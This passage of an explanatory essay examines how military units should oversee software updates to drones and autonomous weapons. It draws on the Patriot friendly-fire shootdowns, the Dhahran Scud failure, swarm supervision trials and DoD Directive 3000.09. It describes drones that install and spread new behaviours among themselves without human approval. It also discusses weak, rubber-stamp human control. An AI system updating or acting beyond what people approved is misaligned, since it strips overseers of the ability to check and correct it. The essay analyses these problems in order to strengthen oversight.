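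Accounts of the final order differ. The Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. According to the official summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's version. Hawley also says that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

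Conditions during the campaign made such mistakes likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each engagement. The panel thought that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

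### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This effectively kept them from fighting, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a distant authority can approve a shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to fire.

The Army later added more oversight of engagement decisions, put cases like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and it still reassigned people before they became truly proficient. Hawley reports that similar errors continued in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

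One of those upgrades, Post-Deployment Build 6, is the closest Patriot example of a field update prompted by losses. The Army wrote the software to correct many of the faults that had surfaced in Iraq, and prepared a unit to test it in 2005 and 2006. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but its crews did not reach the performance objectives. In the test, friendly-fire errors and the conditions that lead to them were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent". Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. Hawley writes that the request to release the software nevertheless mostly ignored these problems.

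An update authority should therefore ask what a new version requires of its users. In the example fleet, a new model might find more vehicles in woodland but make unfamiliar mistakes. The artillery officer, who has learned to spot the old model's errors, would need some practice spotting the new model's errors before the unit relied on it.

### Long quiet periods and repeated false alarms

The general who commissioned Hawley's work summed up the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. They notice problems later than someone actively controlling the system and take longer to work out what is happening. Their skills can also fade. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire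 problems* (2003) acknowledged that Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

Hawley's argument rests on decades of work with Patriot and on earlier research into automation, and the two shootdowns fit it well. But the shootdowns can't show how quickly attention declines or how many breaks would restore it. The aircraft experiments can't show this either, because the cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes.

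This is a good reason for a drone unit to have software, rather than a person, watch the performance chart and alert someone when it crosses a threshold. But alerts may then be rare. With the running total's limit set at 3, the example fleet's commander would get a false alarm only about every 32 weeks. A commander might go months without handling an alert and then, when something goes wrong, have to remember where to find the battery records and whom to call.

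Frequent alerts cause the opposite problem, often called the cry-wolf effect. If most alerts turn out to be false, people answer later ones slowly or not at all. Some scepticism is reasonable, because at the 71% false-alert rate in the earlier weekly example, the next alert is probably false. The danger is that a run of false alerts leads people to assume that all alerts are false. At the same rate, three in a row will be false about 36% of the time (0.71^3), even though the next one still has a 29% chance of being real.

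The studies give only indirect evidence about how fast this happens. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people trusted a system less after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. But according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A unit should therefore be especially careful with a new update after a series of successful ones.

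The best way to limit the cry-wolf effect is probably to tell people how each alert turned out. If the custodian finds that a bad batch of batteries caused last month's losses, the commander should hear that the alert correctly flagged the losses, although the software did not cause them. Otherwise the commander may remember it as another false alarm.

### One person and a hundred vehicles

Swarm trials provide better evidence about workload. In OFFSET, a programme run by the US research agency DARPA, teams took large groups of air and ground robots to the Army's urban training sites. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes exercises about every six months over four years, building up to a test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

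Julie Adams and two colleagues measured the strain on "swarm commanders". The commanders chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments to it rather than steering individual robots. According to Oregon State University, they reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and in the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore physiological sensors.

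Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered broadly yes in the resulting paper, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology, in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, that commanders' estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions. ZME Science reports that having to devise new tactics or reassign tasks, rather than the number of robots, was often what overloaded them.

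That finding should worry anyone planning to ask a swarm commander about updates. Losing six drones forces the commander to reassign their tasks and perhaps change tactics, which is the work that caused overload in the trials. The loss may also trigger the alert, in which case the proposal to change the software would arrive in the few minutes when the commander is least able to consider it. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* addresses the related possibility that a person's workload stays high for some time after the swarm shrinks. If it does, having fewer drones to supervise would bring no immediate relief.

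The trials are also weaker evidence about supervision than the headline number suggests. A commander can complete a mission without noticing that the robots' recognition software has got worse. Checking whether each of 100 vehicles has correctly identified what it sees is a separate job from directing them through a play, and the work grows with the number of reports. If each of 100 drones sent one report every ten minutes and a person needed 30 seconds to check each report, every ten minutes of flying would create 50 minutes of checking, enough to occupy five people full-time.

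### An alert, a cause and a fix on one screen

Patriot's computers classified each track and showed the result to the crew as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for a missile, with no indication that the computers had used unusually broad criteria to classify the track.

An update screen could hide even more. Suppose that after the six-loss week, the example fleet's commander sees the message "Abnormal losses. Cause: recognition drift. Install new version?" A commander who accepts is assuming that the losses reflect a real change, that the software caused it and that the new version will help. On the earlier assumptions, there is a 35% chance that the loss rate has doubled. If it has, suppose there is a 50% chance that the software is the cause, and if it is, an 80% chance that the new version will fix it. The chance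 that installing the new version solves a real problem is then 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 14%.

It would be better to separate the decisions, so that a commander can pause some flights in response to the alert without also accepting the diagnosis or the new version. The screen should also show at least one other plausible cause for the commander to weigh against the diagnosis.

Separate screens would not reduce errors of omission. People who rely on alerts may assume that a model is working well when they receive none, even though it can misplace targets without losing any drones.

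### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Showing uncertainty is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. The cadets responded to information about an adviser's testing, so such information can change what trained people do. But that information was a vague label that did not indicate accuracy. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti warned that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review prompted people to engage critically with the advice and verify it for themselves. For an update, "tested on 1,200 images, 30 of them with snow" would be more useful than "validated" or "92% confident", because a commander operating in snow could see that the update had little testing in those conditions.

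Asking people for their own judgment before they see the machine's should make them less likely to accept its answer uncritically. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, so they can't show how much it helps. It clearly doesn't solve the problem, because members of the public who had already committed to an answer still switched to a wrong one about 18% of the time when the AI was wrong. The step does suit update decisions, which usually allow hours rather than seconds. Before opening the software's diagnosis, the commander could write down the most likely cause of the losses and what evidence would change that view. If the two diagnoses differ, that is a good reason to investigate further.

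Practice with planted faults addresses the weakness that the Patriot inquiries described most consistently. The Defense Science Board's fuller report on Patriot, quoted by Hawley, called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army's later experience suggests that rehearsing famous past mistakes isn't enough, because crews still struggled with situations they hadn't seen. None of this is a controlled test of planted faults, but they also let the trainer, who knows the right answer, count how many faults people catch. An instructor might replay an old week's records with a false diagnosis attached, or offer an update that does worse in fog. These exercises should use only recorded data, since a fake target report in the live system could lead to real shellfire.

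The F/A-18 case is a strong warning about second approvers. Two batteries and a command centre agreed, which made them more confident in the same mistake. Suppose two officers, working alone, would each miss 20% of bad updates. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if both rely on a standard diagnosis screen that makes 15% of bad updates look fine, and only their remaining errors are independent, both will miss about 15%, so the second officer adds very little. A second approver should start from different evidence, such as the raw flight records or another unit's results, and reach a view before learning what the first one decided.

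The swarm trials give some support for limiting operators' workload, although they didn't test a limit on update decisions. The results suggest that capping the number of vehicles would be too crude, because a calm mission with 100 robots may be easier than a chaotic one with ten. It might be better to hold non-urgent update proposals while the operator is reassigning drones, or to send them to somebody who isn't flying anything. Safety actions, such as switching off a faulty function, shouldn't wait until the operator is less busy.

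### Do more approvals just produce more signatures?

A serious objection to adding any of these steps is that people who approve things all day stop thinking about them. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hawley had already seen something similar with Patriot. The rules required "positive human control", but in practice this could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Staff reductions add to the pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps that used the Maven targeting software to match, with 20 people, the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Each of those 20 presumably has far more machine output to judge.

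The objection is right about steps that give the approver no new evidence, too little time or no real power to refuse. The standby rule for Patriot launchers added such a step before each launch, but the officer who took it apparently thought it meant something else. A drone unit could easily repeat the mistake. If its drones automatically install any package waiting when they land, an officer who says "get the update ready" has approved its installation. The screen should show whether automatic installation is on, and the button that installs an update should be clearly labeled as doing so.

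However, the objection doesn't show that all approval is empty, and a unit can test whether a particular step works by planting faults. A low refusal rate is weak evidence, as is a low override rate. If a second approver catches none of 20 faulty test updates that the first approver missed, their true catch rate on such faults is probably below 14%, since anyone with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 20. The unit could then drop the step, or give that person better evidence and more time and repeat the test.

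## What should happen between an alert and an installed update?

New software can reach a drone in flight within seconds, at least in a simulation. Finding the cause of a problem and testing a fix take much longer, and quick delivery pressures people to cut that work short.

### Changing software in flight

The YFQ-44A switched from Hivemind to Lattice in flight on 24 February 2026. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the US Air Force's purchasing of fighters and advanced aircraft, announced the switch at a conference. He said the programme's common software standard had shown that "we're able to make changes very quickly", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

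According to Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026), the aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point before Hivemind took over. Engineers from Anduril and Shield AI had spent months preparing Hivemind in simulations, some of which included real hardware. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) adds that Hivemind's tests covered "handling mid-mission updates", but doesn't explain whether the updates were new orders or new software.

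Anduril's wording suggests that both packages were aboard at take-off. If so, the flight showed that an aircraft can switch between packages it already carries, which is easier than receiving and installing a new one. The switch was part of the test plan, not a response to a fault. Anduril says its remaining tests include weapons integration, flights with several aircraft and work with crewed fighters. None of the three accounts names the person who approved the switch.

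The result could still matter for rollback, because an aircraft that carries an older, trusted package might be able to return to it without landing. But one planned switch is little evidence that this would work, since the older package would need accurate information about the mission so far, including any areas the operator had since put off limits, and might have to take over from software that was already malfunctioning.

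The other well-known demonstration happened entirely in a laboratory. RTX's *In the middle of a mission, these UAVs learned new tricks* (2024) describes a simulation that its subsidiary Collins Aerospace ran in Iowa with Parasanti, a software startup. In the scenario, a helicopter released a team of drones, and crewed aircraft then received intelligence that required the team to change its approach. Another drone flew out and installed the new software in seconds, which saved the team a trip back to the helicopter. Flight tests were still to come, but DefenseMirror reported the event as if a real swarm had received its upgrade in the air.

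People in the scenario learned that the mission had to change, but RTX doesn't say who would have approved the software. According to the company's press release (RTX, 2024), the drones could "teach" each other behaviours "without the need for human intervention". Installation without human intervention is at level 7 or above on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. A faulty package could also spread through a team before anybody had seen it run on one drone, and RTX doesn't mention testing for that in its accounts.

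### From six months to six days

The US Navy has the best-documented record of faster retraining. The director of the Defense Innovation Unit told a conference that operators of the Lionfish, an undersea drone, used to take the software out and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later (Taylor, 2024). The Navy tried a faster process at an exercise in autumn 2023. Participants collected sensor data, trained new detection models and deployed them, according to a Navy commander quoted by ExecutiveBiz. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97% reduction in update time.

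The programme, Project AMMO, has since grown. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the deal would pay for more development, deployment and retraining, and that the work was expanding beyond mines. A year later the Navy awarded the same company, Domino Data Lab, a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to The Star's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026). Domino Data Lab says that retraining time has fallen from 12 months to six days, and that deployment now also takes six days. If deployment starts after retraining ends, a full cycle takes about 12 days.

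These figures all measure speed. Verdict quotes another Navy commander saying that the project has improved the Navy's "ability to detect targets of interest", but gives no detection rate.

Figures with dates are harder to find for Ukraine, although it has what it needs for quick retraining. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes an industry that builds navigation and recognition software for many kinds of platform. The Brave1 Dataroom project shares battlefield data with allied countries for training, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. Neither source establishes how long a Ukrainian unit waits between reporting a fault and flying a corrected version.

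### The fix that arrived a day late

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to how the software handled time.

Patriot's computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. A tenth has no exact binary form, much as a third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Each converted tenth was therefore too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours the error had reached 0.34 seconds, enough to shift the radar's search area for a Scud by 687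 metres.

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack.

| February 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11th | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing that the search area shifts by 20% after eight hours of running |
| 16th | The office releases corrected software |
| 21st | The office warns users that "very long run times" can cause a shift, and tells them a software change is coming |
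| 25th | A battery that has run for more than 100 hours fails to track the Scud |
| 26th | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Patriot lost its target once the shift reached 50%. Since the shift grew steadily, the Israeli data implied a limit of about 20 hours (8 × 50/20). Army officials never did this calculation. They assumed that no one would run a battery long enough for it to fail, so the warning gave no figure for "very long". The battery that failed had started its run at about the time the warning went out.

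The correction took five days to write and release and ten more to reach Dhahran, a delay officials attributed to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. Sending it electronically could have removed most of that delay. But the crews didn't need to wait for new software, because restarting the system set its clock back to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have taken a battery out of service for at most four and a half minutes a day. Six batteries protected the airfields and seaports of Dhahran, so they could probably have taken turns restarting.

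The deaths at Dhahran show how serious a delayed update can be, though a battery that tracked the Scud might still have missed it. Installing updates faster and testing them less also carries risks. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least one to two hours. An untested version with a worse fault could have disabled every battery that received it.

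Dhahran is a reason to deliver a tested fix quickly, but it's a much stronger reason to give units a precise workaround on the first day. A workaround also makes it safer to continue testing. If the crews had been restarting their systems every eight hours, each battery would have lost about half an hour of running time during another week of tests. Without a workaround, every day of testing would have left the soldiers at Dhahran exposed. An update authority should therefore ask what the unit can do today before deciding how much testing to skip.

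### Restrict the flying and save the records

Suppose the six losses in the example fleet come close enough together to push the running total past 3. The commander can limit the damage before knowing the cause. If the loss rate really has doubled to 10%, cutting the week's flying from 40 sorties to 20 brings expected losses back to two. The commander can also have a second analyst check each reported location against another source before the artillery officer sees it. Grounding the whole fleet would prevent more losses, but the artillery needs the fleet's reports.

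A restriction can be narrow if the unit knows which platforms share the suspect software. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A, the General Atomics prototype in the CCA programme, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics paused test flights of that model while ground testing continued. The Air Force kept flying Anduril's YFQ-44A, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The example fleet may not have this option, because all its drones could be running the same version.

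The custodian should copy the records before anyone restarts a drone or installs anything. The copy should include flight logs, settings, mission data and software versions from both healthy and suspect drones, plus anything the lost drones transmitted before contact ended. At Dhahran, a restart would have fixed the timing error but erased the evidence of it.

The Patriots had no built-in recorders, according to GAO. US commanders had portable ones but chose not to use them, fearing they might shut the system down. The Israelis used theirs, and the data revealed the fault. The American worry was reasonable, since a recorder that crashes an air-defence system during an attack could get people killed. Testing the recorders before the war would have shown whether they caused shutdowns, and a drone unit should likewise test any logging it plans to rely on.

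### Find the cause, then choose the remedy

Suppose that engineers replay the 34 surviving flights and find that a drone's position estimate can be wrong by several hundred metres over fresh snow, which was rare in the training images. The error occurs when the drone loses satellite navigation and its software estimates its position by comparing camera images with a stored map. This could explain the losses, because a drone with the wrong position may fly away from home until its battery runs out. More seriously, the drones that did return may have reported targets in the wrong places, because the software uses the drone's own position to locate targets.

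The engineers should test this explanation before accepting it. If it is right, flights without satellite navigation should show large errors over snow but not over bare ground. If the errors are large over both, snow isn't the cause, or at least not the only one.

After the crash, General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* called it "premature to speculate" and said the company was gathering data. A joint review by the company and the Air Force later found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), also from General Atomics, says that "technical authorities" endorsed the software changes after a stringent evaluation. The company announced the return to flight on 21 May, about six weeks after the crash.

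This is a good public example of pausing, diagnosing, correcting and resuming in that order, though the companies and the Air Force haven't described how they tested the correction. Conditions were also much easier than in a war, because no enemy was interfering and the aircraft came down near the company's own airport. A unit at the front might never recover its lost drones.

Helfrich said the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. It is better to find such a fault over a desert than in combat. But Aviation Today (2026) pointed out that when a programme has only a few costly prototypes, one crash can halt the rapid testing it depends on. Small, cheap drones reduce that problem but don't make a wrong target report any less harmful.

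Once the engineers have found a credible cause, the unit has three kinds of remedy. The quickest is to change tactics. For example, the commander could keep the drones away from open snow wherever satellite navigation is unreliable, but this would leave some areas unwatched.

Rollback is nearly as quick, but it only helps if the earlier version handles snow better. Engineers can check within hours by running the recorded images through it. If it was trained on the same summer images, it will probably do just as badly. The last option, an update with a retrained map-matching model, takes longest, but it can wait while the new tactics limit the harm.

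If nobody has found the cause after, say, three days, the commander should review the restrictions. A deadline is useful for making someone look at the problem again, but nobody should install an update based on a guess just to meet it.

### Test on images the developers haven't seen

A developer who can see the test images can tune the model to them, even without meaning to. The tester therefore needs a withheld set that was not used to build the candidate. It should contain whole flights, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a model trained on one would do well on the next. Some flights should also be more recent than anything in the training data.

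In UNITED24 Media, Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at Ukraine's defence ministry, says that developers submit their training and validation code to a secure platform and can't copy the battlefield data. An army could use a similar platform to test software on images that developers never see.

The tester should also limit the number of attempts. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the tester tries each on 200 images. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% by luck. A second withheld set, which the tester uses only for the final choice, would show that this score was inflated.

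An average score can also hide lost abilities. Suppose the withheld set contains 1,000 images and the tester counts how often each version places the drone within 100 metres.

| Ground | Images | Current version correct | Candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 500 | 300 | 450 |
| Open fields | 400 | 380 | 380 |
| Woodland | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 890 |

The candidate's overall score rises from 77% to 89%, but its score in woodland falls from 90% to 60%. The tester should set a minimum score for each type of ground before seeing the results. The developer could then retrain the candidate with more woodland images, or the update authority could approve it only for missions over snow and fields. The second option is faster, but the custodian must then match the version to the mission before every flight.

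Armed forces are also trying to avoid full upgrades by letting one part of a system keep learning. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* describes this for Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system. The company says that waiting months for an update was too slow, and that rushing one could jeopardize a mission. Its solution is to add machine learning on top of a certified baseline and automate much of the testing. Automation is a sensible way to keep up, but certifying the baseline does not validate what the learning part has learned since. The tests have to run again whenever that part changes, on images that reflect current conditions.

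### A small trial with a stopping rule

Suppose the retrained candidate now passes on every type of ground. Technicians install it on two drones, which fly ten sorties between them. Ten sorties are only enough to catch frequent faults. A fault that affects one flight in four has a 94% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.75^10), but one that affects one flight in 50 has only an 18% chance. Before these flights, the custodian should practise removing the candidate and restoring the old version, because an untested rollback may fail when the unit needs it.

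The main trial then compares the two versions. The fleet returns to 40 sorties a week, and staff randomly assign the candidate to half of them. A second analyst continues to check every target report. Some of the old version's sorties will cross snow, where it does badly, so the unit will probably lose a drone or two. That may be acceptable with cheap, unarmed drones. If crews depended on the drones for protection, it wouldn't be, and the unit would have to compare the candidate with past records instead.

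Losses alone are a poor way to judge the candidate. Suppose it halves the true loss rate, from 10% to 5%. After 40 sorties with each version, the candidate would have fewer losses than the old version in about 74% of trials, the same number in 12% and more in 14%.

Position error is much more informative, because staff can measure it on every returning flight by comparing the software's estimate with known landmarks. Suppose the old version is wrong by more than 100 metres on half of its flights over snow without satellite navigation, and a good candidate is wrong by that much on 5%. If the unit allows no more than one bad result in ten such flights, a good candidate has a 91% chance of passing, and a candidate no better than the old version has a 1% chance. Staff should count a drone that doesn't return as a bad result, or the test will leave out the worst errors.

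The update authority can then write down a stopping rule before the trial begins:

1. Roll back at once if a check shows that one of the candidate's reports would have directed fire at civilians.
2. Roll back if more than one of the first ten flights over snow without satellite navigation has a bad position error.
3. Roll back at the fifth loss within the candidate's first 40 sorties. If it has lost two drones or fewer by then, extend it to the whole fleet.
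4. If it has lost three or four, fly 40 more sorties without adding drones. Roll back at the seventh loss in total, and otherwise extend.
5. Remove the candidate if the trial has reached no answer after five weeks.

The table shows how the loss limits would work by themselves, assuming independent losses and rounding to the nearest percentage point.

| Candidate's true loss rate | Extended after 40 sorties | Sent for 40 more | Rolled back within 40 | Extended in the end |
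|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 28% | 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 22% | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| 20% | 1% | 7% | 92% | 1% |

These limits reliably catch a disastrous update, but one that loses drones at twice the normal rate still has a 35% chance of reaching the whole fleet. The rule therefore also includes the position test, and staff should keep a running total for the new version after they extend it. Stricter limits would stop more bad updates but also more good ones.

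The rule is most useful when people want to ignore it. A commander who is short of drones may want to extend the candidate after ten safe sorties, but those sorties prove as little as a run of correct reports does. The chance of ten safe sorties in a row is 60% if the loss rate is 5% per sortie, and still 35% if it is 10%.

Rolling back means returning to the old version with its restrictions still in place, because that version has a known fault over snow. The unit must also recheck any reports the candidate version has already sent. Staff can find these in the artillery's queue if every report carries its software's version number.

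This work needs trained people, who may be scarce. *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026) reports that the US Air Force plans to field 500 CCA aircraft by 2032 but is only starting to work out how to maintain them. The command responsible has about 8,200 vacant posts, some of them for engineers. Because the maintenance plan is at an early stage, the Air Force can still include log storage, side-by-side trials and rehearsed rollbacks before the fleet grows.

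### When should permissions come back?

By the end of a successful trial, the fleet has new software and several temporary restrictions. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli proposes a rule for lifting them: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Under this rule, software should lose a permission as soon as the evidence supporting it fails, and regain it only after good evidence has lasted for some time.

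Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area before attacking. It loses its data link, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so it correctly loses permission to engage. Then the link briefly returns, or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If a single good reading restores full permission, the weapon may attack on evidence that is still poor. Permission may also switch on and off as readings hover around a threshold, which he calls "permission flapping". Hysteresis solved a similar problem for alerts in the example fleet, but here a mistake could cause an attack.

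Oktenli's process has four parts. Designers define what must be true for each kind of action, from navigating to engaging. They set separate rules for losing and regaining permission. They tie each permission to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if the sensor data, navigation solution, target track or model version changes before the software acts. Finally, testers challenge the recovery rule with jamming and decoys and plot the software's permissions throughout to see whether any return too early. Oktenli doesn't propose one waiting time for every system, and notes that reconnaissance platforms that direct artillery have their own needs.

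Suppose the example drones may send a location straight to the artillery officer only when satellite navigation and map matching agree. During jamming, a drone might check once a second, with a 10% chance of passing each check by luck. If one pass restored the permission, the drone would get it back after ten seconds on average. If it needed ten passes in a row, it would almost never regain the permission by luck, provided the checks were independent. But an opponent could produce ten passes with a steady false signal, so the drone should also need evidence from another source. Oktenli suggests independent corroboration, fresh operator input or both, depending on the mission.

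For field updates, the most important rule is that permission lapses when the model version changes. In an in-flight switch like the YFQ-44A's, any permission based on Hivemind's performance would end when Lattice took over. Drones that "teach" each other new behaviours would start with only basic permissions. Oktenli is discussing permission for a particular action in the next few seconds, but the same reasoning applies to approvals that last for weeks. When technicians install the new map-matching model, the example drones should lose permission to send locations without an analyst's check, and regain it only after the trial. A rollback shouldn't automatically restore the old version's permissions, because the conditions that justified them may have changed.

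One obvious objection is that if jamming takes away a weapon's permission to attack, an enemy can create a safe area by jamming constantly. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving a weapon with full authority doesn't defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He wants designers to plan a minimum set of useful actions for poor conditions. A weapon that may no longer engage could still navigate, observe, track a target, relay data or return. A weapon could also keep permission to engage some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

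He adds that restoring permissions too easily could let an opponent use the gaps between brief bursts of interference to influence when the weapon may act. Such bursts can take fewer resources than constant jamming and be harder to locate.

Oktenli's reply is convincing about attacks based on poor evidence, but an enemy who jams an area constantly would still gain some protection from weapons that need outside confirmation. Commanders may have to accept that in a town, but may be unwilling to for a defensive system facing incoming missiles. Oktenli says such a system would need a different recovery rule, but he offers no trial data on how much protection jamming would give or how often permissions would return too early.

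Tying permissions to the software version also gives units a reason to put off updates. A commander who expects to lose direct reporting for two weeks after every installation may prefer to keep flying a version with a known fault. The tester can shorten the wait by running the withheld tests before installation, so only the evidence from real flights remains to be collected. The update authority can also suspend the old version's permissions when engineers confirm a serious fault, so a unit can't keep them by refusing the fix.

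## When does an update need new testing, legal review or approval?

In the United States, the main rules for updates are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 text requires some retesting after any change to a weapon that has been through operational tests, and a legal review for a modification. An autonomous weapon also needs a new review by three of the Pentagon's highest officials if the change takes it well outside what they approved before. These rules do not apply to unarmed drones, and the directive is due for replacement.

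### Has the Pentagon rewritten the directive?

President Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some new rules may not be public. The 2023 text is the latest public version and is probably still in force.

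The directive was issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The memorandum requires a review every year, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then head of the office that receives requests for senior review, calling the 2023 revision "not a major policy change". The next revision could go further because it must fit a presidential policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce argument in Washington over whether the existing guardrails are adequate. The memorandum does not specify whether an approval granted under one year's text remains valid after the next year's revision.

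### Retesting, legal review and senior review

An update triggers new testing more easily than it triggers legal review or approval. After a weapon's initial operational tests, the Department of Defense requires "appropriate" testing of "any further changes to the system", to confirm that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much is appropriate. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require repeating operational testing for the whole system. For example, an update might let a munition go straight from "tracking" to "engaging", skipping the "awaiting operator" state it used to pass through. Such an update could require the most testing, even if engineers changed only two lines of code.

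The heads of the armed services must also ensure that lawyers review intended modifications to a weapon against domestic and international law. The clause sets no minimum size for a modification, though it refers to other Pentagon directives for the procedure. Read literally, it would require legal review of every changed setting. No legal office could keep up with that if models changed weekly, so someone has to decide first which updates need review.

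Senior review has the highest threshold and happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval.

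Two rounds of review suit a new aircraft better than a retrained model. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, which engineers don't hold when they retrain a model in six days. An update authority could treat the decision to build a candidate version as the start of development, but the directive has no rule for this.

The directive treats fast correction as a safety feature. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that monitoring can identify changes in the environment, the input data and how units use the weapon. The directive sets no numerical standards for reprogramming speed or monitoring.

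### How much change is "substantial"?

The directive's glossary doesn't define "substantially", and the scope of the earlier approval matters as much as the size of the change. Three updates to a hypothetical weapon show how hard the word is to apply. Suppose senior officials have approved, for use against tanks in open country in one border region, a loitering munition that selects its own targets.

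If technicians correct the position of a bridge on the munition's map, nothing in the approval changes. If they load a map of a nearby city, that should trigger a new senior review, even though the supplier might describe both files as a "map update". The software and the recognition model stay the same, but the munition will now fly over streets full of civilian vehicles, and a model that works well at the front can produce mostly false reports in a town. Farmland just outside the approved region is harder to judge, but would be easier if the approval described the environment by features such as traffic and building density, as well as by place.

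A retrained recognition model is the hardest of the three cases, partly because of the word "algorithms". The Department of Defense's testing manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. On that definition, engineers who retrain a recogniser on new images using the same process have a new model but the same algorithm. A programme office could then argue that retraining never changes the "system algorithms", however differently the weapon behaves afterwards. This argument is weak because the definition applies to the manual and not to the directive, whose stated aim is to prevent failures that lead to unintended engagements. The manual also warns that repeated training on identical inputs can produce different models, so using the same process does not guarantee the same weapon.

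The difference between two models is also hard to measure. If the approved model mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank and the new one mistakes two, the developer can call this an increase of one percentage point, while a critic can call it a doubling. A model that is better at everything still "differs", but sending every improvement to three senior officials would discourage people from making any. The scope test can help if the original approval states minimum scores for each kind of ground and target. There is then a good case that a model meeting them all is still covered by that approval.

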